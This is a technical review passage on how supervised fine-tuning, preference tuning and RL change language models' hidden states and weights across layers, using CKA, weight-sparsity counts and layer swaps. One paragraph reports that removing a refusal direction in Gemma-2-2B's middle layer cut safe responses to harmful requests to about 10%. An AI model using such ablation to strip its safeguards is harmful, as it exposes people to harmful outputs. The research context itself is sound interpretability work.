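In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) extended the finding to GPT-2, which generates text as chat models do. They computed ordinary CKA on 100 sentences, each represented by a 768-dimensional vector. Unrelated random data of that size would score about 0.88, so their curves probably understate how much fine-tuning changes the hidden states.

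These results may not apply to chat models, which still predict the next token from the same vocabulary as their base models. Their top layers therefore need to change less than those of a model given a new output layer for a different kind of output. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) shows that changing the output of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, from discrete action tokens to continuous numbers reshaped the final third of the network but left the early and middle layers intact. Versions with the same output format but different training tasks differed much less near the output.

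### Supervised fine-tuning in OLMo 2 and Mistral

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of SFT by comparing the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2, at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and of Mistral-7B. They excluded Llama, Gemma and Qwen because their chat versions combine SFT with preference training, which would have mixed the two effects. They used 1,000 inputs from each of seven datasets, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and Wikipedia text.

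In OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Mean shift stayed below 1 for most of the network and jumped to more than 12 in the final five layers. Cosine similarity also fell sharply near the output.

Part of the jump in mean shift comes from scale. When Zhao and colleagues measured each model separately, the base and SFT curves almost coincided. In the last fifth of the network, the largest singular value of the hidden-state matrix rose above 500 in both models. Hidden states therefore spread much more widely near the output with or without SFT, which inflates the mean shift there. Overall scale doesn't affect CKA, so it can't explain the drop in CKA.

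### How large a fall to 0.94 is

CKA is a cosine, and cosines change slowly near 1. A score of 0.98 means an angle of 11 degrees between the two models' Gram matrices, and 0.94 means 20 degrees. Scaling both centred Gram matrices to a norm of 1 gives a distance between them of

$$\sqrt{2\,(1-\text{CKA})}$$

which is 0.20 for a CKA of 0.98 and 0.35 for 0.94. A layer with a CKA of 0.98 has therefore already covered more than half the distance seen at the last layer. Since the reported scores are only "above 0.98" up to layer 56, the plateau could hide a good deal of gradual divergence.

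In the four-prompt example, fine-tuning preserved one feature and scrambled another, making it unrelated to its old values. If $r$ is the variance of the scrambled feature divided by that of the preserved one, CKA is $1/(1+r^2)$. A score of 0.94 would mean that the scrambled feature accounted for 20% of the variance, and 0.98 would mean 12.5%. The high scores in the middle layers are therefore compatible with the complete loss of a feature that accounted for an eighth of the variance, and a truth or confidence signal could account for much less. Slight distortions in many directions could produce the same scores, so CKA alone can't show which kind of change occurred.

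The finite-sample bias of ordinary CKA and the averaging over tokens both raise the scores, so the true drop may be larger than 0.06.

The bias may also affect the shape of the curve. It raises CKA scores most where hidden states use many directions, and Zhao and colleagues found that effective rank, an estimate of the number of directions in use, collapses in the last fifth of the network. The bias would then shrink in the same layers where CKA drops, so CKA could fall there even if the models were equally similar at every layer. Debiased scores for each layer would show how much of the drop remains. Cosine similarity, which doesn't have this bias, also falls, which suggests that at least some of the drop would remain.

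A score of 0.94 still indicates a close relationship. It is well above the average for unrelated models in the fingerprinting study, although that study used only the last token.

### Weights, probes and layer swaps in the same models

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and measured how much each layer's attention matrices changed. In OLMo 2 13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. They suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it travels back through the network.

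Layers with larger weight changes also had lower cosine similarity between the hidden states of the base and SFT models, with a correlation of −0.79. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that change steadily with depth will correlate. The measure of weight change also leaves out the feed-forward networks and does not divide by the size of the original weights.

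Zhao and colleagues also decoded each layer's output directly into a next-token prediction. In OLMo 2 32B, accuracy stayed below 5% for the first 50 layers, rose above 60% on MMLU over the last 14, and fell to 52% at the final layer. They link this rise to the emergence of task adaptation. However, a base model must also turn its hidden states into next-token predictions by the last layer, so the rise does not show what SFT changed. Layer 50 may also contain the relevant information despite its low accuracy, but in a form that the output layer cannot yet decode.

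Layer swaps test the effect on behaviour more directly. Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between the base model and its SFT counterpart, in both directions. On MMLU with OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001 and replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. On 1,000 questions, 0.003 is three answers. They report that the pattern recurs across datasets and models, and they attribute the tiny effects to the similarity of the two models. At face value, swapping layers at any depth made almost no difference to MMLU accuracy. However, the experiment did not measure confidence, which could change even if accuracy stayed the same.

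### Why tuning the middle layers worked best

The selective-tuning experiment used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Zhao and colleagues divided each network into five equal segments and concentrated the added matrices in some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with segments given as relative depths.

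| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best middle segments | Segment at one end only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 19% | not stated | 13.5% (0.8 to 1.0) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 37.5% (0.2 to 0.4) | not stated |
| OLMo 2 13B | 27% | 30% (0.2 to 0.8) | 22% (0 to 0.2) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 29% | 32% (0.2 to 0.6) | 25% (0 to 0.2) |

The paper calls the best segment of the 7B model "upper-middle", but it numbers segments from the input, so this one is in the lower middle.

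SFT changes the hidden states of the top layers most, yet training only the top layers works badly. These findings are compatible because updating layer 15 changes the input to every layer above it, so the last hidden state changes even if the weights of the later layers stay the same. Comparing hidden states layer by layer shows where the differences have become large, which may be well above the layers whose training changed the model's behaviour.

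The large weight changes near the output have a similar explanation. If those layers receive the strongest training signal, their weights will change a lot whether or not the changes help. An update confined to those layers can also use only what the lower layers have already computed. On a mathematics problem, it may change how the model presents the answer without improving how the model reaches it. Zhao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the 1B model's poor score. Their experiment shows what training can achieve when confined to certain layers, but ordinary SFT may not achieve its results the same way.

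The headline gain of almost 10 points calls for some caution because it compares the best of several segment choices with a single baseline, and the advantage was only 3 points for the 13B and 32B models. The best 7B score was also higher than the best 13B and 32B scores, which suggests that something other than the models' ability limited these results.

In a finer split, training one tenth of OLMo 2 13B's layers at a time gave the highest accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, for the layers between 0.4 and 0.5 of the model's depth (47.7%) and the lowest for the last tenth (38.2%). The two tenths between 0.6 and 0.8 scored 45.0% and 42.2%, no better than the first tenth at 45.0%. These results fit a peak around the middle better than the broad plateau from 0.2 to 0.8 that Zhao and colleagues describe.

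Tuning the middle layers also changed the 13B model's perplexity least. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, here computed on the text of an instruction-following test. It was 14.53 for the base model, 14.54 after tuning the layers between 0.4 and 0.8 of the model's depth, 14.65 after tuning the top fifth and 14.70 after tuning every layer. This ordering matches the researchers' view that updates near the output overwrite existing knowledge, but the values differ by only about 1%.

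*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that freezing the late layers removed the gains from RL fine-tuning of vision-language models, which suggests that the middle layers are not always the best ones to train. This experiment differs from the GSM8K one in training method, task and kind of model, and any of these differences could explain the opposite result.

### Evidence of change in the middle layers

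Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on more than 60 language tasks together, and also trained a separate specialist model for each task. They then used CKA to measure how similar the base model and the multi-task model were to each specialist at each layer. High similarity to the translation specialist, for example, would suggest that the model already represents translation prompts as a specialist does.

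The base model's similarity to the specialists generally declined with depth. The multi-task model followed a different course:

- In layers 1 to 9, it was often less similar to the specialists than the base model was, which Zhao, Ziser and Cohen interpret as learning general features shared across tasks.
- In layers 10 to 15, relative depths of 0.31 to 0.47, it became highly similar to all of them. They call these transition layers and place the most significant changes there.
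- In layers 16 to 32, it stayed similar to them, with smaller refinements up to the output.

The specialists differ most from the base model in the higher layers, which is consistent with a late drop in base-to-SFT similarity. The multi-task model begins to match the specialists in the transition layers, so a model could become specialised at a depth of 0.4 and still differ most from its base at 1.0. For question answering from memory, the base model was already very similar to the specialist. This suggests that fine-tuning reorganises little for factual questions, though CKA could easily miss a change in a small confidence signal.

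The study is limited to one model and low-rank LoRA updates, which may not produce all the changes that full fine-tuning would. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen could not identify any transition layers on seven tasks left out of training.

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) report a similar band of layers in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*. They further fine-tuned each of five chat models on five datasets. To find the layers that mattered most, they replaced small groups of layers in the fine-tuned model with the original layers and recorded the loss on test data. Separately, they computed the CKA between neighbouring layers of the original chat model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this similarity dipped between layers 8 and 14, relative depths of 0.25 to 0.44, and changed little after layer 15.

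Replacing the layers at the dips in neighbour similarity, where the original model's representation changed fastest, tended to raise the loss most. Across the 25 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between neighbour similarity and loss after replacement ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, training only the five layers with the lowest neighbour similarity also reduced the loss faster than training the five with the highest. But the correlation was much weaker in the Llama-2-7B base model, ranging from −0.31 to 0.15. The result therefore concerns further training of a chat model and may not apply to training a base model into a chat model.

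Liu and colleagues also examined what the largest principal component represents at layer 12 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they removed it during multiple-choice questions, 87% of the responses kept their meaning. The most common effect was a change in template phrases, such as a cheerful opening line. CKA gives the largest component the most weight, so at such a layer it may mainly measure how the model will phrase its response. CKA could then fall because fine-tuning changed the model's style, or stay high even though the model's assessment of the answer changed.

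Average similarity scores can hide changes in individual tokens, because most tokens barely change. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran identical plain text through the base and chat versions of six Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and counted the tokens whose two hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share was 13.0% at a relative depth of about 0.35, 17.1% at 0.55 and 12.7% at 0.75. The share is fairly flat across these depths, with a slight peak in the middle. The deepest layers tested come before the region where similarity drops in OLMo 2 32B, so these results neither confirm nor contradict a late rise in divergence.

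Galichin and colleagues also tested whether these differences involve new directions. They trained sparse autoencoders on the base models' hidden states and used them to reconstruct those of the chat models. Moving from ordinary text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The reconstruction remained accurate at all three depths. However, on the tokens whose hidden states had changed most, the two models shared only 10–50% of their active features. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features respond to different inputs, which they call feature drift.

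Refusal is a case where a difference in hidden states affects behaviour. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests were mostly different in the base and chat models, with only 5 in common. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Fine-tuning had thus changed refusal through a middle layer, using features that the base model already had. A confidence signal could in principle change in the same way, keeping its direction but responding to different questions.

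### Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning

The successive stages of fine-tuning affect hidden states differently. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed Tülu-3.1-8B, a model built from Llama-3.1-8B by SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They tracked effective rank at checkpoints in each stage. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$-th principal component, the effective rank is

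$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Two components with equal variance give an effective rank of 2, while a 90–10 split gives 1.38.

The effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of directions they spread over, rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during reinforcement learning. The model's answers also became less varied during reinforcement learning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the reinforcement-learning model solved more than its DPO predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. This narrowing would be consistent with rising confidence, though Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. They measured only the last token at the last layer, so the result does not show at which layers the effects of the two kinds of training diverge.

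Changes in opposite directions can differ in size. *PRISM* (2026) compared models before and after RL fine-tuning and found a linear CKA above 0.998 at every layer, for three models and three types of input. By this measure, RL changed every layer less than SFT changed the last layer of OLMo 2 32B. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared the two methods on Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training task. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, with comparable performance on the task. The study used a variant of CKA that considers only each input's nearest neighbours, so its 0.94 is not directly comparable to the 0.94 for OLMo 2.

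Other methods also find smaller changes after RL than after SFT. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that a linear approximation around the base model predicts the outputs of RL-tuned models well but those of SFT models badly. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used a dictionary of features trained jointly on the base and fine-tuned models. SFT added many features found almost only in the fine-tuned model and abandoned others, while RL largely kept the original set. The large turnover after SFT is hard to reconcile with feature drift, in which the old features remain adequate. The studies that found turnover and drift used different models and training data, so SFT may cause either one depending on what it teaches.

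RL may change models less than SFT partly because of its KL penalty. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models on mathematics and programming. SFT shifted their scores on 15 aspects of behaviour, such as truthfulness and refusal, by an average of 5.0 percentage points, against 1.5 for RL. During SFT, the hidden states kept moving away from those of the starting model even when some behaviours partly recovered. Adding a KL penalty to SFT in two of the models cut the average shift from 4.7 points to 2.3 at the strongest setting, which was still more than the shift under RL.

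High similarity after RL can hide changes in the model. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) found that RL with verifiable rewards preserved the overall arrangement of inputs but permanently changed which inputs were close neighbours. A change in confidence could be even harder to detect. Doubling the unembedding weights would make the model more confident in every leading answer, yet CKA would remain exactly 1 at all layers. A score of 0.998 therefore cannot rule out a large increase in confidence.

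## How much each layer's weights change

Subtracting one checkpoint's weights from the other's can reveal changes that CKA misses. For example, doubling the unembedding weights would leave CKA at exactly 1. Comparing weights also needs no prompts, so pooling, token positions and chat templates cannot affect the result. However, the size of a weight change gives little indication of its effect on the hidden states or the answers.

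### The size of an update and the share of weights it changes

Let $W_\ell$ be the weights of layer $\ell$ in the base model and $\Delta W_\ell$ the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert_F$ measures the size of the update. A layer with large weights can absorb a larger update, so the relative weight change divides by the norm of the original weights:

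$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell\rVert_F}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert_F}$$

Other studies count weights instead. For a threshold $t$ and a layer with $N_\ell$ weights, the share changed is

$$s_\ell(t) = \frac{\#\{\,|\Delta w| > t\,\}}{N_\ell}$$

The same relative weight change can occur with very different shares of weights changed. In a layer whose weights all have the same magnitude, changing every weight by 1% gives a relative weight change of 0.01 and a share of 100%. Changing one weight in a hundred by 10% gives the same relative weight change, but a share of 1%.

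### How number formats hide small updates

Most open-weight models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. Near a weight of 0.01, those values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than 0.00003 rounds back to the original value. The gap is about 0.004 just below 1 and 0.008 just above it. In float32, values near 0.01 are about a billionth apart, so almost any training step would change the stored weight.

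Training software often keeps a float32 copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 when saving. AdamW, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0000005, a typical value for preference tuning and RL, a weight of 0.01 needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its saved value changes. Training can therefore change every weight slightly and still leave most of the saved values identical.

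*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treats two bfloat16 weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. This threshold doesn't affect weights larger than about 0.002 in magnitude, because neighbouring bfloat16 values there are already further apart than that. For smaller weights, it discards some changes that bfloat16 rounding preserved.

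The table shows how much this matters for some of their checkpoints. GRPO and PPO are reinforcement learning (RL) algorithms. DPO, KTO and SimPO are preference-tuning methods that Mukherjee and colleagues also class as RL.

| Fine-tuned model | Method | Unchanged, threshold 0.00000001 | Unchanged, threshold 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 76.0% | 81.4% |
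| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | 59.4% | 89.1% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 71.8% | 96.0% |

The threshold makes almost no difference for DeepSeekMath but changes the result by nearly 30 points for two of the Mistral models. Even at the stricter threshold, more than half the stored weights in each of these models are unchanged.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

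Using the threshold of 0.00001, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 68.5% to 96.0% of weights stayed the same after RL or preference tuning, compared with only 6% to 15% after SFT. A further checkpoint in their appendix, a Mistral model trained with the preference method ORPO, falls below the RL and preference-tuning range at 53.2%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights unchanged even after more than 8,000 steps of RL directly from its base model.

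In the two models examined layer by layer, RL left a similar share of weights unchanged at every depth and in every type of weight matrix, so there is no sign that it concentrates its updates near the output. SFT may differ, since Zhao and colleagues found that attention weights in OLMo 2 13B changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the training data. In RL, a model usually learns from its own responses, to which it already gives fairly high probability, so a small adjustment is enough. SFT often uses text from people or other models. The comparison held when they separated the data from the method:

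- SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged.
- DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.
- Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a GRPO run barely mattered, lowering the unchanged share from 69.8% to 68.8%.

These comparisons partly rely on public checkpoints, which can differ in learning rate and number of training steps as well as in data. A lower learning rate would increase the share of unchanged weights simply because more of the updates would be too small to survive rounding.

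Rounding would also produce two of the paper's other findings. Layer-normalisation weights barely changed, the one exception to the even pattern. These weights are often close to 1, where bfloat16 values are further apart than they are near 0, so small updates would be lost. Runs with different random seeds also changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of 60.5% against 36.7% expected by chance. A small update is more likely to change a small weight than a large one, and every run from the same starting model begins with the same small weights.

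Mukherjee and colleagues argue that RL trains a distinct subnetwork. They repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The restricted runs had slightly higher average scores than the originals, 41.9 against 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for an RL method called PRIME. The final weights matched the original run's for 94.0% of weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME. All of them matched when the allowed difference was raised to 0.0001.

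The scores are good evidence that the frozen weights were not needed. The perfect match is weaker evidence. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight needs at least 200 steps in one direction to move by 0.0001, so many weights in the untrained starting model might pass the same test.

### Why another study found dense updates

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with two SFT models and one RL model and found that about 98% of the weights had changed in all three. Only the RL figure conflicts with Mukherjee and colleagues. The SFT figures are unsurprising because the training text came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

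A difference in number format could account for the share. If at least one of the two checkpoints stored its weights in float32, and the comparison counted any difference at all, then even a light RL run would appear to change nearly everything. The format cannot account for the size of the changes, which was also nearly the same in all three models:

| | SFT, short answers | SFT, long reasoning | RL |
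|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 97.83% | 97.80% | 97.81% |
| Total change magnitude | 29,462 | 29,034 | 29,134 |
| Normalisation weights changed | 55.23% | 55.23% | 55.23% |

The training recipes make such close agreement very unlikely. RL ran for 140 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. SFT also ran for about 140 steps (one and a half passes through 47,000 problems in batches of 512), but at a learning rate 50 times higher. Even if each RL step contained four separate updates, as the batch sizes suggest, SFT could have moved the weights roughly 12 times as far. It is also hard to see how three separate training runs would each change exactly 55.23% of the normalisation weights.

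The most likely explanation is that the reference checkpoint was not the one the three models started from. If all three were compared with a more distant model, the difference they shared would be much larger than the differences between them, and the three columns would look almost the same. The paper also reports 1.44 billion changed weights, but 98% of a 14-billion-parameter model would be about ten times that, so the table contains at least one error. The measurement is weak evidence against sparse RL updates until someone repeats it with a confirmed starting checkpoint.

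Bai and colleagues conclude from the matching totals that behaviour depends more on the training objective than on how much the weights change. Their table cannot support that conclusion if the reference was wrong, though other evidence suggests the same thing.

### When a small update looks sparse

The mid-training study *PRISM* measured both the size of weight changes and the share of weights that changed in the same models. Mid-training is an extra phase of next-token training between pretraining and fine-tuning, and *PRISM* used about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text for it. In Granite-3.3 8B, mid-training produced a relative weight change of 0.175, while the RL that followed produced a change of 0.0003, about 580 times smaller.

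*PRISM* counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than 1% of its own value. By that standard, 9.3% of weights were unchanged after mid-training and 95.9% after RL. The paper describes RL as a sparse, surgical refinement, but an update spread evenly over every weight could give similar figures. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, and each receives an independent random nudge from a second bell curve that is $r$ times as wide. The share of weights that move by more than a fraction $t$ of their own value is then

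$$s = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{r}{t}$$

For RL, with $r = 0.0003$ and $t = 0.01$, the formula gives 2%, and the study found 4.1%. For mid-training, with $r = 0.175$, the formula gives 96%, and the study found 90.7%. Real weights do not follow a bell curve exactly, so the match need not be perfect. Most of the apparent sparsity could still come from the small size of the RL update, since tiny nudges can move a weight by 1% only if it is already close to zero. The paper reports that the contrast holds at any threshold from 0.1% to 10%, but the even-nudge formula predicts that too.

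In the same study, most of the weight change during RL came in the first 200 to 400 steps, while the share of weights past the 1% threshold grew from about 1.5% to about 5%. Such small updates are consistent with the CKA above 0.998 between the models before and after RL.

### Small updates with large effects

After mid-training, RL changed the weights of Granite-3.3 8B by only 0.0003 but raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks from 29.5 to 41.8. Mid-training had raised the score from 11.2 to 29.5, so RL added about two-thirds as many points with less than a five-hundredth of the weight change. RL applied directly to the base model changed the weights by a similar amount, 0.0004, but left scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, close to zero.

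An update's direction matters as well as its size. *PRISM* compared mid-training on mathematics and code with mid-training on mathematics, code and science. The relative weight changes were almost equal, at 0.177 and 0.175, but the two updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.52. After the same RL training, the models scored 35.5 and 52.9 respectively on a test of graduate-level science.

A small change to a layer's weights can have a large effect on its output. Suppose a layer multiplies a 4,096-dimensional hidden state by the identity matrix, which has a Frobenius norm of 64. Fine-tuning doubles the output along one direction and leaves the rest unchanged. This update has a norm of 1, so the relative weight change is $1/64$, or about 1.6%. The output changes by 100% for a hidden state along that direction and not at all for one at right angles to it. A random update of the same norm would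 change the output by about 1.6% for every hidden state.

If a single direction in a layer's activations carried a signal about whether a claim is true, fine-tuning could double that signal's strength with a weight change too small to stand out. A large weight change could also have no effect if it altered only the layer's response to directions that never occur in its inputs.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) examined the effects of RL on the output instead. It used reasoning texts written by RL-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B and compared the next-token probabilities of the RL and base models at every position. It measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 0.69 nats. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one RL recipe, DAPO, and at more than 98% for a more conservative one,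 SimpleRL. SFT changed the probabilities at many more positions.

They then tested whether the few divergent positions affected accuracy. On the AIME 2024 problems, they let the base model write each solution but drew a token from the RL model wherever the two disagreed strongly. With SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, matching the RL model. When they instead put about 29 base-model tokens into each of the RL model's solutions, accuracy fell back to 8%. DAPO had improved the model more, to 45%, and reproducing that gain took about 280 replacements per solution, while undoing it took 173.

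The RL models mostly chose tokens that the base model already ranked highly. At the divergent positions, the RL model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices had a base-model probability below 1%. But DAPO changed some of the base model's confident predictions, while SimpleRL mainly changed uncertain ones.

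RL may still have changed the model's confidence at the other positions, since the measured divergence can be small or zero when the leading token stays the same but becomes much more probable. In their main analysis, Meng and colleagues computed the divergence using only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%. If the base model gives "Canberra" 70% and the RL model gives it 95%, both reduced distributions contain only "Canberra" and the divergence is zero. Meng and colleagues found similar sparsity with estimates of the full distributions. But if "Sydney" is the only alternative, the full divergence between 70% and 95% is still only 0.06, below their 0.1 threshold for a highly divergent position.

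### How small differences add up through the network

An even spread of weight changes does not produce an even spread of hidden-state differences. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a difference introduced at layer 5 is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a later layer removes it. If $e_\ell$ is the difference between the two models' hidden states after layer $\ell$, then for small differences

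$$e_\ell \approx e_{\ell-1} + J_\ell\, e_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell$$

The term $\delta_\ell$ comes from the changed weights of layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the layer's update responds to a change in its input, so it can amplify or reduce the inherited difference.

Suppose that $J_\ell$ is zero, the hidden state keeps a fixed length, and each of 32 layers introduces a difference of 1% of that length. If the differences point in unrelated directions, the squares of their lengths add, and the total after $k$ layers is $\sqrt{k}$%. If they all point the same way, the total is $k$%. The last column below gives the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states when the differences all point the same way, at right angles to the base model's hidden state.

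| After layer | Unrelated directions | Same direction | Cosine similarity, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8% | 8% | 0.997 |
| 16 | 4.0% | 16% | 0.987 |
| 32 | 5.7% | 32% | 0.952 |

In the aligned case, every layer contributes equally, but about three-quarters of the fall in cosine similarity occurs in the second half of the network. This is because cosine similarity falls with the square of the difference when the difference is small, which makes early differences look smaller and late ones larger. Readers could easily mistake a plot of these values for evidence of late divergence.

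In real networks, the differences can be larger or smaller than this calculation suggests. Hidden states often grow longer with depth, which makes differences from early layers proportionally smaller. Later layers may also amplify some of these differences and cancel others. Still, if RL changes all layers about equally, as Mukherjee and colleagues found, a useful default expectation is that the two models' hidden states drift further apart towards the output, even if the late layers play no special role.

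The layers whose weights change most may not be the ones where change matters most. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) trained more than a thousand SFT models and found that accuracy gains correlated most strongly with weight change in the middle layers. This fits with the success of tuning only the middle layers of OLMo 2. The correlation across models does not establish that the middle layers caused the gains, since a better dataset might both improve accuracy and happen to change those layers more.

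### What happens when every layer changes equally

Layers near the output may also diverge most because training changes their weights most. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested this explanation with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, from about 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but the set also included Mamba and RWKV, which don't use standard attention.

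Billa fine-tuned the models on sentences from Wikipedia with several training objectives. One was causal language modelling, which is next-token prediction, and another was a variant in which the model fills in masked spans. Two contrastive objectives, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, train the model to produce similar hidden states for two versions of the same sentence. For each run, Billa averaged the hidden states over the tokens of 290 test inputs and compared them before and after fine-tuning at seven relative depths from 0.1 to 1. The main measure was Procrustes distance, which here ranges from 0 to about 1.41. Billa then fitted a straight line through the seven distances. A positive slope means that change tends to increase towards the output.

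The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs without the special control described below, and CKA gave the same sign every time. In 76 of these runs, the training setup itself favored a positive slope. Billa froze the bottom half of the network in 38 of them, which all but guarantees a positive slope, and used lower learning rates for lower layers in the other 38. Of the remaining 114 runs, 113 still had positive slopes.

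The slope can be positive even when the largest change is not at the output. When Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, the distance rose from 0.13 at a depth of 0.1 to 1.18 at 0.4, stayed close to that level up to 0.9 and dropped to 0.57 at the last layer. The fitted slope was still 0.418, among the steeper slopes for small transformers that generate text.

Models also differed greatly in how concentrated the change was. Measured by CKA and summed over the seven depths, the last layer accounted for 98% of the change in GPT-2 and all of it in OPT, but only 47% in Pythia. In GPT-2 trained on next-token prediction, the Procrustes distance rose from 0.147 at a depth of 0.9 to 0.795 at the last layer. Fine-tuning may have changed the last layer much more, but outlier dimensions could create the same jump by masking changes in the other dimensions until a final normalisation shrinks the outliers.

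To remove the effect of unequal weight changes, Billa introduced an equal-step control. After every training step, it rescales each layer's update so that

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert_F}{\lVert W_\ell\rVert_F} = 0.001$$

The direction of the update stays the same, but no layer can change proportionally more than another in a single step. If larger updates near the output fully explained the slope, it should disappear. The table gives the results for next-token prediction. In sequential models, such as Llama and Qwen, the feed-forward network in each layer works on the output of attention. In parallel models, attention and the feed-forward network take the same hidden state as input, and the layer adds their outputs.

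| Model | Layer design | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Among the small models, the slope became steeper in both sequential models, weakened in CodeGen and vanished in Pythia. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, this order reversed, and Pythia had a steeper slope than OPT. Layer design alone therefore does not explain the results, and two sizes from each family are too few to establish how the effect changes with scale.

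In Pythia-160m, the distance rose from 0.37 at a depth of 0.1 to 0.96 at 0.4, then fell to 0.48 at the output. A straight line through this hump is flat, which explains the zero for this model. With equal steps, Pythia's hidden states changed most around the lower middle of the network.

The slope also depended on the training objective. In BERT, it remained for all four objectives that Billa tested with equal steps. In the four small next-token models, it always vanished or turned negative with SimCSE, and with Barlow Twins it stayed positive only in OPT and GPT-2. Billa suggests that contrastive training sends almost no signal to the early layers of these models, so forcing those layers to take full-sized steps mostly adds noise.

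Billa interprets a surviving slope as evidence of depth structure beyond the size of the updates. A simple possible explanation is that differences accumulate through the residual stream, which would produce a rising profile even when every layer changes equally. This would be enough to explain GPT-2 and OPT, but not the hump in Pythia-160m. The hump could arise if the model's later layers cancelled part of the difference or if its hidden states grew quickly enough to dilute it.

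The control also changed the amount of training. Billa chose a step size meant to produce about as much overall change as standard training, but Pythia's distances were 0.37 to 0.96, compared with 0.09 to 0.28 in the standard run. A step of 0.1% repeated about 15,000 times would move the weights about 12% from their starting point even if the steps went in random directions. That is hundreds of times the relative weight change *PRISM* measured after RL.

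Standard training showed the same pattern at larger scale, with positive slopes in all 12 additional runs on OPT and Pythia models between 1.3 and 6.9 billion parameters. With next-token prediction, the slope ranged from 0.179 to 0.219 for OPT and from 0.131 to 0.174 for Pythia across all sizes. However, above 1.4 billion parameters, Billa used LoRA instead of changing all the weights and did not repeat the equal-step control.

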